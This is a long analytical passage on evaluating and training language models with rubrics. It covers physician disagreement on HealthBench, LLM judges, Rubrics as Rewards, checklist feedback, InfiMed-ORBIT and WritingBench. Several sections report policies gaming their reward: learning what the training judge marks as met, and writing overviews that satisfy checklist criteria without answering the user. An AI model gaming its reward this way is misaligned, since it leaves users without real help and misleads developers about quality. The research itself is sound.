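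Two things did predict disagreement. One was the quality of the answer, measured by how often physicians marked its criteria as met. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and to split on borderline ones. Some of this is automatic, because a split vote moves an answer's pass rate towards the middle. When Borgohain and Mariathas calculated quality without the case being judged, the effect remained but explained only 3.0% of the disagreement. They cite a similar pattern among pathologists reading breast biopsies, whose agreement was 75.3% overall and 48% for borderline abnormal cells.

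The other predictor was missing information. For part of the dataset, physicians had separately classified the uncertainty in each conversation by group decision. Uncertainty is reducible when the user has left something out or phrased it ambiguously, as when a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age. It is irreducible when medicine has no clear answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio |
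|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement are the disputed cases divided by the undisputed ones. They are 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 with reducible uncertainty and 0.132/0.868 = 0.15 with none, so reducible uncertainty makes the odds about 2.55 times as high. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. The physicians were judging answers rather than diagnosing the patient, so two who were equally unsure of a diagnosis could still agree that an answer admits the uncertainty. But if the child's age is missing, they may make different assumptions about it and reach different views of the same advice.

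Adding the missing details to conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but nobody has tested this by having the revised cases graded again. The uncertainty categories explain only 3.4% of the disagreement. Conversations with missing details may also have criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the model asked for enough context.

### Is the disagreement permanent?

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that physicians' disagreement sets a largely structural ceiling on agreement in medical evaluation, which better rubrics alone will not raise. Their data can't establish this, because 94.1% of cases had only two graders. When two graders disagree, nobody can tell whether one of them made a mistake or whether physicians in general would split evenly.

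No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that they can't separate two possible sources of disagreement. One is what psychologists call occasion noise: a doctor might mark a criterion as "not met" on Monday and "met" on Friday. Averaging more labels would reduce this noise. The other is that doctors might have settled but different views of that kind of case, and more labels would measure that division more precisely without removing it. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest showing physicians the same cases again. They cite a study in which pathologists who reread biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time, so occasion noise could be substantial here too.

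Disagreement on individual criteria can have a large effect on a whole answer's score. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare and had two physicians grade an answer to nearly all of them. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of individual criteria, about the same rate as in HealthBench, but their scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average. A benchmark's average over thousands of answers can still be fairly stable because many of these differences cancel out, but they can't cancel out in the reward for a single answer during training.

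### What GPT-4.1's score against physicians means

In OpenAI's check, GPT-4.1 scored a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' labels. Macro-F1 gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, although physicians chose "not met" in only 23% of their decisions, so the score doesn't mean 70.9% accuracy. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

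Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the score of 0.709 reflects the physicians' disagreement more than any weakness in the model. A judge can't reach 1, because it must contradict one of two physicians whenever they disagree. But a rough calculation from the paper's figures puts the highest possible score well above 0.709.

Suppose two physicians grade 1,000 cases. At the rates in the study, both would say "met" in about 658 cases, both would say "not met" in 117, and they would disagree on 225. Scoring one physician against the other gives a macro-F1 of 0.68. A judge that matched the physicians on all 775 undisputed cases would score about 0.84 if it guessed on the rest, and 0.80 if it marked them all as "met", the least favourable choice. GPT-4.1 therefore did slightly better than a second physician would, but it must have contradicted physicians on some cases where they agreed with each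 other.

Machine-learning researchers have long treated agreement between people as a ceiling on a model's performance. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) challenged this assumption with examples from biomedical text analysis. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) then tested it with simulations. Richie and colleagues simulated two annotators who followed the same rule but made random errors, and trained a simple model on a mixture of their labels. The annotators agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.58, while the model agreed with them at 0.67.

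The reason is that a comparison between two people includes the errors of both. If two physicians are each right 85% of the time and err independently, they agree on 74.5% of cases (0.85² + 0.15²). A perfect judge would agree with each of them on 85% of cases. In simulations by Richie and colleagues, the model lost this advantage when it lacked too much of the information the annotators used.

Disagreement between physicians limits how accurate they can be on average. When two physicians split on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong, so if they split on 22.5% of cases, their average accuracy can't exceed about 89%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives a more general bound for any number of annotators, which also applies to the average annotator rather than the model.

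A judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other can still be wrong, because the judge and the physicians may share a mistaken belief. Two judges with the same macro-F1 can also make very different errors. One might be too lenient about hedging, while the other might miss when an answer fails to send a patient to hospital in an emergency.

### The same judge on 197 items

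Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) later found much closer agreement in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, which tested whether models could withstand misleading questions. A software agent chose a HealthBench criterion that a model's answer had met, then rewrote the question to make the model violate it, for example by adding distracting details. GPT-4.1 judged whether the new answer still met the criterion, and its judgment matched the physicians' final decision on 189 of 197 items (95.9%).

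The two results can both hold because the tests differed in several ways. The physicians on Pan and colleagues' team first reviewed the criteria for 200 conversations and kept only the criteria with a clear boundary between pass and fail. They discarded criteria about style, such as conciseness, which left eight conversations with no criteria. The team also dropped five items whose criteria conflicted. On the remaining criteria, two physicians agreed with a kappa of 0.897, compared with roughly 0.36 in OpenAI's data.

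The reference also differed, because a third physician decided where the two disagreed. GPT-4.1 therefore had to match one settled label instead of two conflicting ones, which can raise measured agreement. In an image-labelling experiment in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), a judge's decisions had a kappa of between 0.53 and 0.58 against each of four people, and the same decisions had a kappa of 0.73 against the four people's majority verdict.

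The 95.9% is an accuracy and the 0.709 is a macro-F1. Pan and colleagues don't report how many of the 197 items were "met", so the accuracy can't be converted into a macro-F1.

Settled labels can also make a judge look better than physicians when it isn't. Hisada and colleagues compared nine judges with labels that physicians had reviewed and corrected. The judges had macro-F1 scores of 0.795 to 0.851, while two individual physicians compared with each other scored 0.756. But when compared with the corrected labels, those physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than every judge. This comparison favors the physicians, because their own decisions helped form the corrected labels. On a small set of HealthBench's original labels, which nobody had reconciled, judges scored about 0.67 and physicians 0.73.

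*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tests physicians more fairly by keeping each physician's own labels out of the reference used to judge them. Three physicians grade each answer, and the researchers compare each physician's grade with the verdict shared by the other two. If those two disagree, a fourth physician decides.

The high agreement in the study by Pan and colleagues also weakens the case for a structural ceiling on agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion made little difference to disagreement, but they could compare only 34 criteria, most of which call for a value judgement. Their data can't show whether much more specific criteria would reduce disagreement. Pan and colleagues changed the answers and the graders as well as the criteria, so the higher agreement may not come from the criteria alone.

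Some of HealthBench's criteria also have defects that could be fixed. Hisada and colleagues found a rubric for a conversation about postpartum depression that awarded 7 points for suggesting that the patient split or skip a dose of her antidepressant, but deducted 10 for suggesting this without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first. Such contradictions can be corrected without losing anything the benchmark should measure. Dropping every criterion that physicians dispute would also raise agreement, but the benchmark would no longer measure qualities such as conciseness.

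## Rubrics as Rewards, a training method tested on medicine and science

OpenAI needed 262 physicians to build HealthBench. A developer can afford that for one test, but training may require rubrics for tens of thousands of questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model write a rubric for each training question, guided by a reference answer, and used the rubric scores as the reward in GRPO. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, and presented the method at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

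### Turning a reference answer into a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues set four requirements for a rubric. Expert guidance should determine which facts, reasoning steps and conclusions it requires. The criteria should cover all the important aspects of quality, including style and safety, and list likely errors as well as good features. Each criterion needs a weight, so that factual accuracy counts for more than clear writing. Each should also be self-contained, so that a judge can decide it without specialist knowledge. Such a judge could check whether an answer "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours", but not whether it "gives a suitable dose".

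GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, and o3-mini wrote them for a similar number of science questions. Each model received a question and its reference answer, with instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria and label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a likely mistake). The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so the models usually wrote close to the minimum. The reference answers came from existing datasets and served as a substitute for expert guidance, although stronger language models may have written some of them.

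One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full correction is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents), but the recommended starting dose is only 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The published rubric has seven criteria, shown here with the weights Gunjal and colleagues assigned to each label.

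| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full correction | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation of 780 mEq before giving the lower dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
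| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
| Does not mention the risks of correcting too quickly | Pitfall | 0.9 |

If the reference answer had given the wrong dose, the rubric would require the wrong dose too, and no later step would catch the mistake.

The question also resembles an exam question more than a HealthBench conversation, because it supplies every number and has close to a single right answer. Half of the medical training questions concern diagnosis, and the average question is 45 words long. A good HealthBench score after this training would therefore mean the model had learned something that carries over to a rather different task.

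### Explicit and implicit aggregation

In explicit aggregation, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria (5.3 in the example).

Suppose one reply applies the formula and uses the patient's values accurately, but recommends giving all 780 mEq in the first four hours and mentions no risk. It scores (1.0 + 0.7)/5.3 = 0.32. A second reply recommends 150 mEq, explains why and mentions the risk, but shows no working. It scores (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9)/5.3 = 0.49. GRPO would favour the second, safer reply, but the one recommending five times the reference dose would still get about two-thirds as much reward.

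This calculation assumes that the pitfall is worded "Mentions the risks of correcting too quickly". Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the error. But their published example and their instructions to the model that writes the rubrics both describe the error itself. If a criterion were worded that way and kept its positive weight, the dangerous reply would earn the 0.9, and the two scores would swap.

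In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the answer and the whole labelled rubric, then returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the developer rescales to a 0 to 1 scale. The developer doesn't have to choose numerical weights, but no one can see how much each criterion counted. The method is the same as direct rating except that the judge can consult the rubric, so comparing the two shows what the rubric adds.

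Explicit aggregation lets a developer see which criteria an answer missed, and some of the judge's errors cancel out in the sum. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of this second effect in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and have the same variance, the variance of the total is that shared variance divided by (Σw)²/Σw², where w are the weights. For the seven weights above, the divisor is 28.09/4.37 = 6.4, so the noise variance falls to less than a sixth. Errors that affect many criteria at once, such as leniency towards confident writing, don't cancel.

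Bhattarai and colleagues use explicit aggregation with partial credit for each criterion. Their judge can also read a source passage that the policy cannot. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions drawn from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. It received 71.7% of the available reward on unseen questions and improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to those documents.

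With 16 answers and 7.5 criteria, the judge makes 120 decisions for explicit aggregation but gives only 16 ratings for implicit aggregation. A ten-point scale produces more ties, which give GRPO no training signal. Implicit aggregation still did better overall in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, who suggest that fixed weights are hard to tune and can be brittle.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that a fixed weight reflects how much a criterion ought to count, but not how well it separates the answers the policy is currently writing. Their alternative uses a model from exam design. In the model's standard form, an answer of quality θ meets a criterion with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the criterion's difficulty and a, its discrimination, measures how sharply that probability rises with quality.

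A network predicts a and b from the question and the wording of the criterion. The method then estimates an answer's quality from the full pattern of criteria met and missed. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, it averaged 1.7 points above ordinary GRPO across four test sets. The approach assumes that every criterion in a rubric reflects one shared quality, which is doubtful for a criterion such as an overdose warning, because an otherwise excellent answer may omit it.

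### The 31% gain

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion parameters. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and GRPO used the scores to update the model. For comparison, the team repeated the training with other rewards. One rated the answer directly, another rated it against the reference answer, and a third used the same four general criteria for every question, which were whether the answer was correct, complete, concise and helpful.

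Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical models on HealthBench and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Implicit aggregation scored up to 31% higher than direct rating on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so an increase from 20 points to 26.2 would count as 31%. The fixed list of four criteria did worse than the task-specific rubrics. The researchers attribute this to requirements and common errors that general criteria miss.

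The comparison with direct rating also gives rubrics an unfair advantage, because the rubric writer had read a reference answer and the judge giving direct ratings had not. Rubrics did only slightly better than the judge that compared each answer with the reference, though Gunjal and colleagues call the difference consistent.

GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the HealthBench evaluation. The test used physicians' criteria that the medical models had not trained on, but a policy could still have learned what kind of sentence GPT-4o-mini marks as meeting a criterion. Direct rating used the same judge but did not train the policy to pass individual criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues later tested directly whether policies exploit the judge that trains them. The GPQA-Diamond result is less vulnerable to this problem because a program can usually extract the chosen option. The gain there was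 much smaller.

### Separating the rubric from the reference answer

A second experiment allows fairer comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and trained on about 3,500 of the others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
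| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

Without a reference answer, using a rubric instead of direct rating raised the score by 8.1 points, from 23.9% to 32.0%. With a reference answer, it raised the score by 4.2 points, from 31.7% to 35.9%. Adding a reference answer to direct rating raised the score by 7.8 points, nearly as much as the rubric did without one, so a large part of the total gain came from the reference answer.

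Even the weakest rubric method did about as well as rating against a reference. Gunjal and colleagues write that it significantly surpasses reference-based rating, but the difference is 0.3 points, too small to support that claim. The result is still useful for a developer who has no reference answers.

Gunjal and colleagues also report two scores, 35.9% and 37.2%, for what appears to be the same configuration, with rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers. It isn't clear why the scores differ, but the 1.3-point difference is larger than the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that the model writes better rubrics than physicians. It is still striking that the model's rubrics did as well as the physicians' rubrics, because physicians had written the criteria used in the test.

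Fine-tuning, which trains the policy to imitate expert answers, scored lowest. A policy that imitates concise answers would be at the same disadvantage on HealthBench as the physicians who answered its questions without help.

The rubric writer does not have to be a stronger model than the policy. In another comparison without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.9%, still about 8 points above direct rating. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from dividing the question into parts, and only some from the medical knowledge a stronger model puts into the rubric.

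Gunjal and colleagues also removed parts of the rubric in turn. With only the Essential criteria, the score was 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, perhaps because a model can't easily predict which mistakes the policy will make. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. Given the unexplained variation between runs, this doesn't prove that the labels do harm, but it also doesn't support the requirement that criteria carry different weights.

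Finally, they varied the judge used in training. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 22.0% under direct rating and 26.7% with rubrics. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were almost identical (24.9% and 25.0%). With GPT-4o-mini, they were 25.3% and 27.9%, a relative gain of 10%. Rubrics helped most with the smallest judge, as Gunjal and colleagues conclude, but the benefit did not shrink steadily as the judges grew.

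Another test measured the judges without any training. For 3,027 HealthBench conversations, the team paired a clinician-approved answer with a version that o3 had deliberately made worse, for example by removing a warning. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often with a rubric than with direct rating. However, a checklist is well suited to detecting a missing warning. And if the approved answer was also the reference answer for the rubric, the judge was in effect comparing that answer with a list of its own contents. Rubrics written without a reference avoid this second problem and also beat direct rating, but by less.

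### Checklist feedback

Many requests to a chatbot have no reference answer. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) derived their criteria from the user's instruction and the ways answers to it can fail. They trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions.

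Small models first write several answers of varying quality to an instruction. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then lists the ways an answer could fail as yes-or-no questions, each with an importance from 0 to 100. The team compared this method with asking the larger model for a checklist directly. In a manual check of 50 instructions, 90% of the new method's questions tested a single thing, compared with 68% for the direct method. People preferred the new method's checklists more often (56% to 38%). On completeness, the new method scored higher in the manual check but lower in an automatic check by GPT-4o.

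The judge scores each question from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 such scores to reduce noise. Language models are unreliable at counting letters or finding exact keywords, so a model writes a short program to check such requirements. The method averages the program's result with the judge's score.

Viswanathan and colleagues used direct preference optimization instead of GRPO. The policy wrote two answers to each instruction, and the weighted checklist score determined which was better. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist question and trained the policy to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. This method is simpler than GRPO and takes less compute, but the policy gets no feedback on the answers it would write as it improves.

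In early trials, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which could satisfy the task-specific criteria in a checklist without helping the user. The team therefore added a fixed criterion of maximum importance to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly, without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone.

The team also trained the same policy with the same judge and a nearly identical prompt, but no checklist. On InFoBench, which measures how many of an instruction's requirements an answer satisfies, the policy's score fell from 78.1 to 76.1 with this training and rose to 84.1 with checklist training. The checking programs may account for some of the difference, but the result supports the main finding of Gunjal and colleagues that a judge gives a better reward when it has specific criteria.

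The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that checklists are better than reward models. Training with ArmoRM, an existing reward model, gave 83.5 on InFoBench, only 0.6 points less than training with checklists. Skywork, another reward model, beat checklists by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, which compares whole answers. The advantage of checklist feedback was consistency, since no other method improved the policy on all five benchmarks. Its results look strongest on a benchmark that scores requirements separately, as the checklist reward did.

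### InfiMed-ORBIT and retrieved criteria

In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench as a source of examples for new medical rubrics. They converted its conversations and criteria into embeddings, except those in HealthBench Hard, which they kept for testing. For each new medical consultation, the system retrieves the most similar conversations and criteria, and a language model uses them as examples to write a rubric. The main dataset has 2,082 consultations and 25,020 criteria, about 12 per consultation.

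The reward is the sum of the weights of all criteria met, with negative weights for harmful content. Wang and colleagues don't divide this sum by the maximum, which makes little difference in GRPO. They skip any group in which all answers score nearly the same. Between training stages, they restart from the best version of the policy so far and make its sampling more random, so it tries a wider range of answers.

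The policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was trained with Qwen3-30B-Instruct as the judge, and GPT-4.1 graded the final evaluation. A policy that had only learned the training judge's tendencies would have gained less in that evaluation than if the same model had judged both. These are some of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's scores on HealthBench Hard before and after training.

| | Before training | 2,000 consultations | 28,000 consultations |
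|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 7.0 | 27.5 | 37.3 |
| Completeness | 0.8 | 38.1 | 48.9 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 31.8 | 38.1 |
| Context awareness | 0 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 45.3 | 42.1 |

Completeness rose far more than accuracy, and communication quality fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to safety constraints in the rubrics. The policy's answers also grew longer during training, which may have contributed. By comparison, GPT-4.1 scored only 13.2 overall, with 0 for completeness. The small model probably learned to cover the points that HealthBench rubrics typically include, and it is less likely that it overtook GPT-4.1 in medical knowledge to the same degree.

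Retrieved examples improved the trained model's score considerably. In tests graded by GPT-OSS-120B, the untrained model scored 7.2. Training with model-written rubrics raised the score to 10.7 when the rubrics were written without retrieval and to 17.9 when they were written with retrieved examples. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to more specific rubrics, since those written without retrieval repeated nearly the same criteria across cases 16 times as often. But the retrieved examples came from HealthBench, the benchmark used in the test. The team excluded the test conversations and filtered the remaining examples for similarity, but HealthBench reuses its consensus criteria across conversations and has a recognisable style, so some of the gain may come from learning those criteria and that style. A test with rubrics from an unrelated source would help to separate the two explanations.

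A physician reviewed 686 of the generated criteria, from cases on which the judges had disagreed most, and considered 90.7% of them clinically meaningful. This suggests that the method produces sensible rubrics.

Wang and colleagues also tried to save computation by removing criteria that the untrained policy already met most of the time. This cut the number of criteria from 25,020 to 14,411, and the final score barely changed (19.9 compared with 20.2). Stricter limits on criteria reduced the score to between 17.9 and 18.7. Keeping only the hardest 701 consultations reduced it further, to 14.5. Easy cases and criteria that the policy usually meets can still help the policy improve, unlike criteria that it always meets.

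### Rubric rewards in released models

Developers have also used rubrics to train medical models for release. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes rubrics built by experts and models together, with weights from −10 to 10, as in HealthBench. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter Baichuan-M2 model scored 34.5 on HealthBench Hard, slightly below the best InfiMed-ORBIT model, which has 4 billion parameters.

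*Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that the next version scored 65.1 on HealthBench and 44.4 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 63.3 and 42.0 for GPT-5.2 at its high setting. It also reports a hallucination rate of 3.5%, the lowest in the comparison. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) describes another medical model, Shanzhi-M1, which was trained from Qwen3-32B using a rubric-based reward model. Its developers kept the training data separate from HealthBench.

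These scores show that such models can compete with much more general systems on HealthBench. They do not show how much the rubric rewards contributed, because a new version of a product usually combines changes to the base model, the data and several stages of training. The controlled experiments better isolate the effect of the reward, but they used much smaller models.

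## WritingBench and its machine-written criteria for each writing task

The medical training experiments mostly drew their rubrics from reference answers or from criteria written by physicians. Requests for writing rarely come with either. A company that asks for a slogan, a speech or a contract bid would accept many different texts, and what counts as good depends on the request. In *WritingBench*, Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) had a language model write five criteria for each task, using only the request and any source material that came with it. The team, mainly at Alibaba, released the benchmark in March 2025 with 1,239 tasks in Chinese and English.

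### From a model's draft to a finished task

WritingBench has six domains: academic and engineering writing, finance and business, politics and law, literature and art, education, and advertising and marketing. These divide into 100 subdomains, from patents and court judgments to lesson plans and song lyrics. For each subdomain, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote requests that a user might make.

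A model then revised the requests, following instructions from a short list. It could add a word limit, a required format, a style or the user's personal circumstances, ask for more specific content, or shorten the request to one sentence. It also listed the documents a writer would need, such as a company's financial report for a market analysis.

Thirty annotators who had passed tests of specialist knowledge collected public documents to match the requests and extracted the relevant passages. Five experts then rewrote unclear or unrealistic requests and cut irrelevant material. For example, they might change a request for a legal opinion to refer to particular clauses of the supplied statutes.

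The documents make some of these tasks very long. The average task has 1,546 tokens and the longest has 19,361, compared with averages of 87 in LongBench-Write, an earlier test of long answers, and 1,210 in HelloBench, another earlier benchmark. A model that writes fluently but ignores the figures in the documents should lose points. People mostly corrected requests that models had generated, so the mix of tasks may differ from what users ask for.

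Literature and art accounts for 242 tasks, about a fifth of the total, and even these include greeting messages, book reviews and game designs. A model's overall score therefore mainly measures professional and practical writing.

### Five criteria and one average

The model that writes the rubric receives the task and an instruction to produce five strict criteria that can separate answers of similar quality. Each criterion has a name, a description and an explanation of which answers earn 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 or 9–10 points. In the template, 5–6 is for work that meets basic expectations, 7–8 for strong work with minor shortcomings, and 9–10 for work with no noticeable issues.

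The judge then scores the answer on each criterion separately, giving a whole number from 1 to 10 and a reason that refers to specific passages. The answer's overall score is the average of the five scores. Unlike HealthBench, WritingBench has no weights or negative points.

One task is to write advertising copy for a pet grooming salon. The copy must include a main slogan of 10 to 15 words, a second slogan of 15 to 20, a service tagline of 8 to 12 and a brand promise of 10 to 15. It should be warm, cheerful and memorable, and convey professional grooming and thoughtful care for the owners. All four lines in Gemini 1.5 Pro's response are too short. The main slogan, "Pamper Your Pet, Delight Your Heart", has six words, the second slogan has 14, and the tagline and brand promise have six each.

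Suppose the five criteria for this task covered the word limits, tone, memorability, professional care and attention to owners. (These are invented for illustration.) If the judge gave the answer 2 for the word limits and 8 for everything else, its score would be

(2 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8) / 5 = 6.8

An answer with perfect lengths and otherwise the same qualities would get 8.4. Failing one criterion completely lowers the score by at most 1.8 points, because each criterion counts for a fifth and the lowest mark is 1. This limit may be reasonable for a slogan that is a few words short, but it is much less reasonable for a contract that omits the price or a market report with invented sales figures, which would also lose at most 1.8 points unless the fault affected several criteria.

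The criteria can also overlap. Relevance and adherence to the request appear separately in the instructions, so a model may write a criterion for each and count the same fault twice. This overlap can give one aspect of the writing more influence than the rest, even though the criteria are weighted equally.

The slogan task also requires the judge to count words. Viswanathan and colleagues used short programs for this kind of check. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is less precise for complicated length requirements, such as separate limits for each section, and suggest combining it with fixed rules.

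### Agreement with human preferences

To test the criteria, Wu and colleagues chose 300 tasks that covered all 100 subdomains. For each task they selected two answers at random from different models. Five annotators with training in linguistics decided which answer was better or declared them equal. The researchers then checked how often a judge's scores led to the same choice as the annotators'.

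WritingBench compares its task-specific criteria with two fixed sets designed by experts, one applied to every task and one with different criteria for each domain.

| Judge | Same criteria for every task | Criteria for each domain | Criteria for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 69% | 40% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 59% | 87% |
| WritingBench's critic model | – | – | 83% |

Wu and colleagues summarise the result as 83% agreement for their method, against 65% and 59% for fixed criteria. That comparison changes the judge as well as the criteria, because the 83% comes from their own critic model and the other two figures come from Claude. With the same judge, task-specific criteria raised agreement from 65% to 87% for Claude and from 69% to 79% for ChatGPT-4o, a gain about half as large.

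With 300 pairs, a figure such as 83% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way from random sampling alone. The order of the three judges is therefore uncertain, but the advantage over fixed criteria is too large for chance to explain easily.

The results for domain criteria are odd. Wu and colleagues attribute them to the variety of tasks within each domain, but that variety should be an even greater problem for criteria that apply to all tasks, and those did better. The 40% agreement is also below the 50% expected from random guessing if the annotators always picked a winner. Ties may partly explain this, since the annotators could declare two answers equal, but the March paper doesn't describe how the researchers counted them.

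The two sets of criteria also had different writers: people wrote the fixed criteria, and a model wrote the task-specific ones. The comparison therefore can't show whether an expert who read each task would have written better criteria than the model. Gunjal and colleagues had compared expert-written and model-written rubrics for health questions, and the two led to similar results.

Random pairing probably makes the test easier than ranking the best models would be. Wu and colleagues evaluated some models that write very poorly, and almost any judge can tell a coherent report from a repetitive one. If 60% of the pairs were easy and the judge agreed with people on 97% of them, it would need to agree on only 62% of the close pairs to reach 83% overall. Wu and colleagues don't report agreement separately for easy and close pairs, or how often the five annotators agreed with one another.

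WritingBench also told its annotators to base their choices on the request's requirements. That standard suits criteria derived from the request, and it is sensible for a tender document. But a reader of a short story might choose differently, because a story can follow every instruction and still be dull.

### The critic model and its 2,048-token limit

Testing one model on 1,239 tasks takes 6,195 judgements, which is expensive with a large commercial model. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a cheaper judge, called the critic, by fine-tuning the small model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 50,000 examples collected with larger models. Each example included a task, a criterion, an answer, a score and a reason. The critic thus learned to imitate other models' scoring, and Wu and colleagues used human preferences only afterwards, to test it.

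According to the March paper, Wu and colleagues capped the critic's input at 2,048 tokens, although the models under test could write up to 16,000. Taken literally, this cap would make the benchmark nearly unworkable, because the input has to include the task, the criterion and the answer, and 171 of the tasks are longer than about 3,000 tokens by themselves.

The 2,048-token maximum almost certainly applies to the score and explanation that the judge writes, and "input" in the March paper was probably a mistake. Wu, Mei and colleagues revised *WritingBench* for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, and the revised version explains the limit as a way to keep the judge's *output* efficient and reliable. The settings in the project's code repository, X-PLUG's *WritingBench* (2025), also list a maximum length of 2,048 for scoring and 16,000 for writing answers.

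A small critic model may judge a long report less reliably than a slogan, even with the whole text available. The human test in the March paper has no breakdown by length. Most models stopped at about 3,000 tokens, so the problem affects fewer answers than the 16,000-token limit suggests.

### A narrow range of scores

In the March results, the ten larger general-purpose models scored between 7.01 and 8.55. A gap of 0.2 between two of them equals one extra point on one of the five criteria. By the template's descriptions, most of these models write strong text with minor shortcomings, and the averages show little about how their writing differs.

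Domain scores are even closer together. DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model, received between 8.5 and 8.7 in all six domains, and Qwen-Max received between 8.3 and 8.5. These models may write patents and poems equally well, or the critic may give competent prose about 8.5 whatever its purpose.

The NeurIPS revision spread the scores out. The team reduced the benchmark to 1,000 tasks, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the criteria, and asked people to check that they were reasonable. It also trained a new critic on about 155,000 examples scored by Claude. These are the critics' scores for some models in both versions.

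| Model | March 2025 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.55 | 7.70 |
| Qwen-Max | 8.37 | 7.16 |
| o1-preview | 8.15 | 6.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.95 | 6.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.78 | 6.21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.01 | 5.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.43 | 5.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B after training | 8.49 | 7.44 |

The gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B grew from 1.54 to 2.65 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Some scores on individual requirements fell sharply. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on length criteria dropped from an average of 8.0 in March to 6.0 in the revision, which better fits its performance on the slogan task. Because the tasks, criteria and critic all changed, the two tables don't show which change was responsible.

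The new critic agreed with people 84% of the time, compared with 67% and 58% for fixed criteria. Scores were spread more widely, with almost no change in measured agreement.

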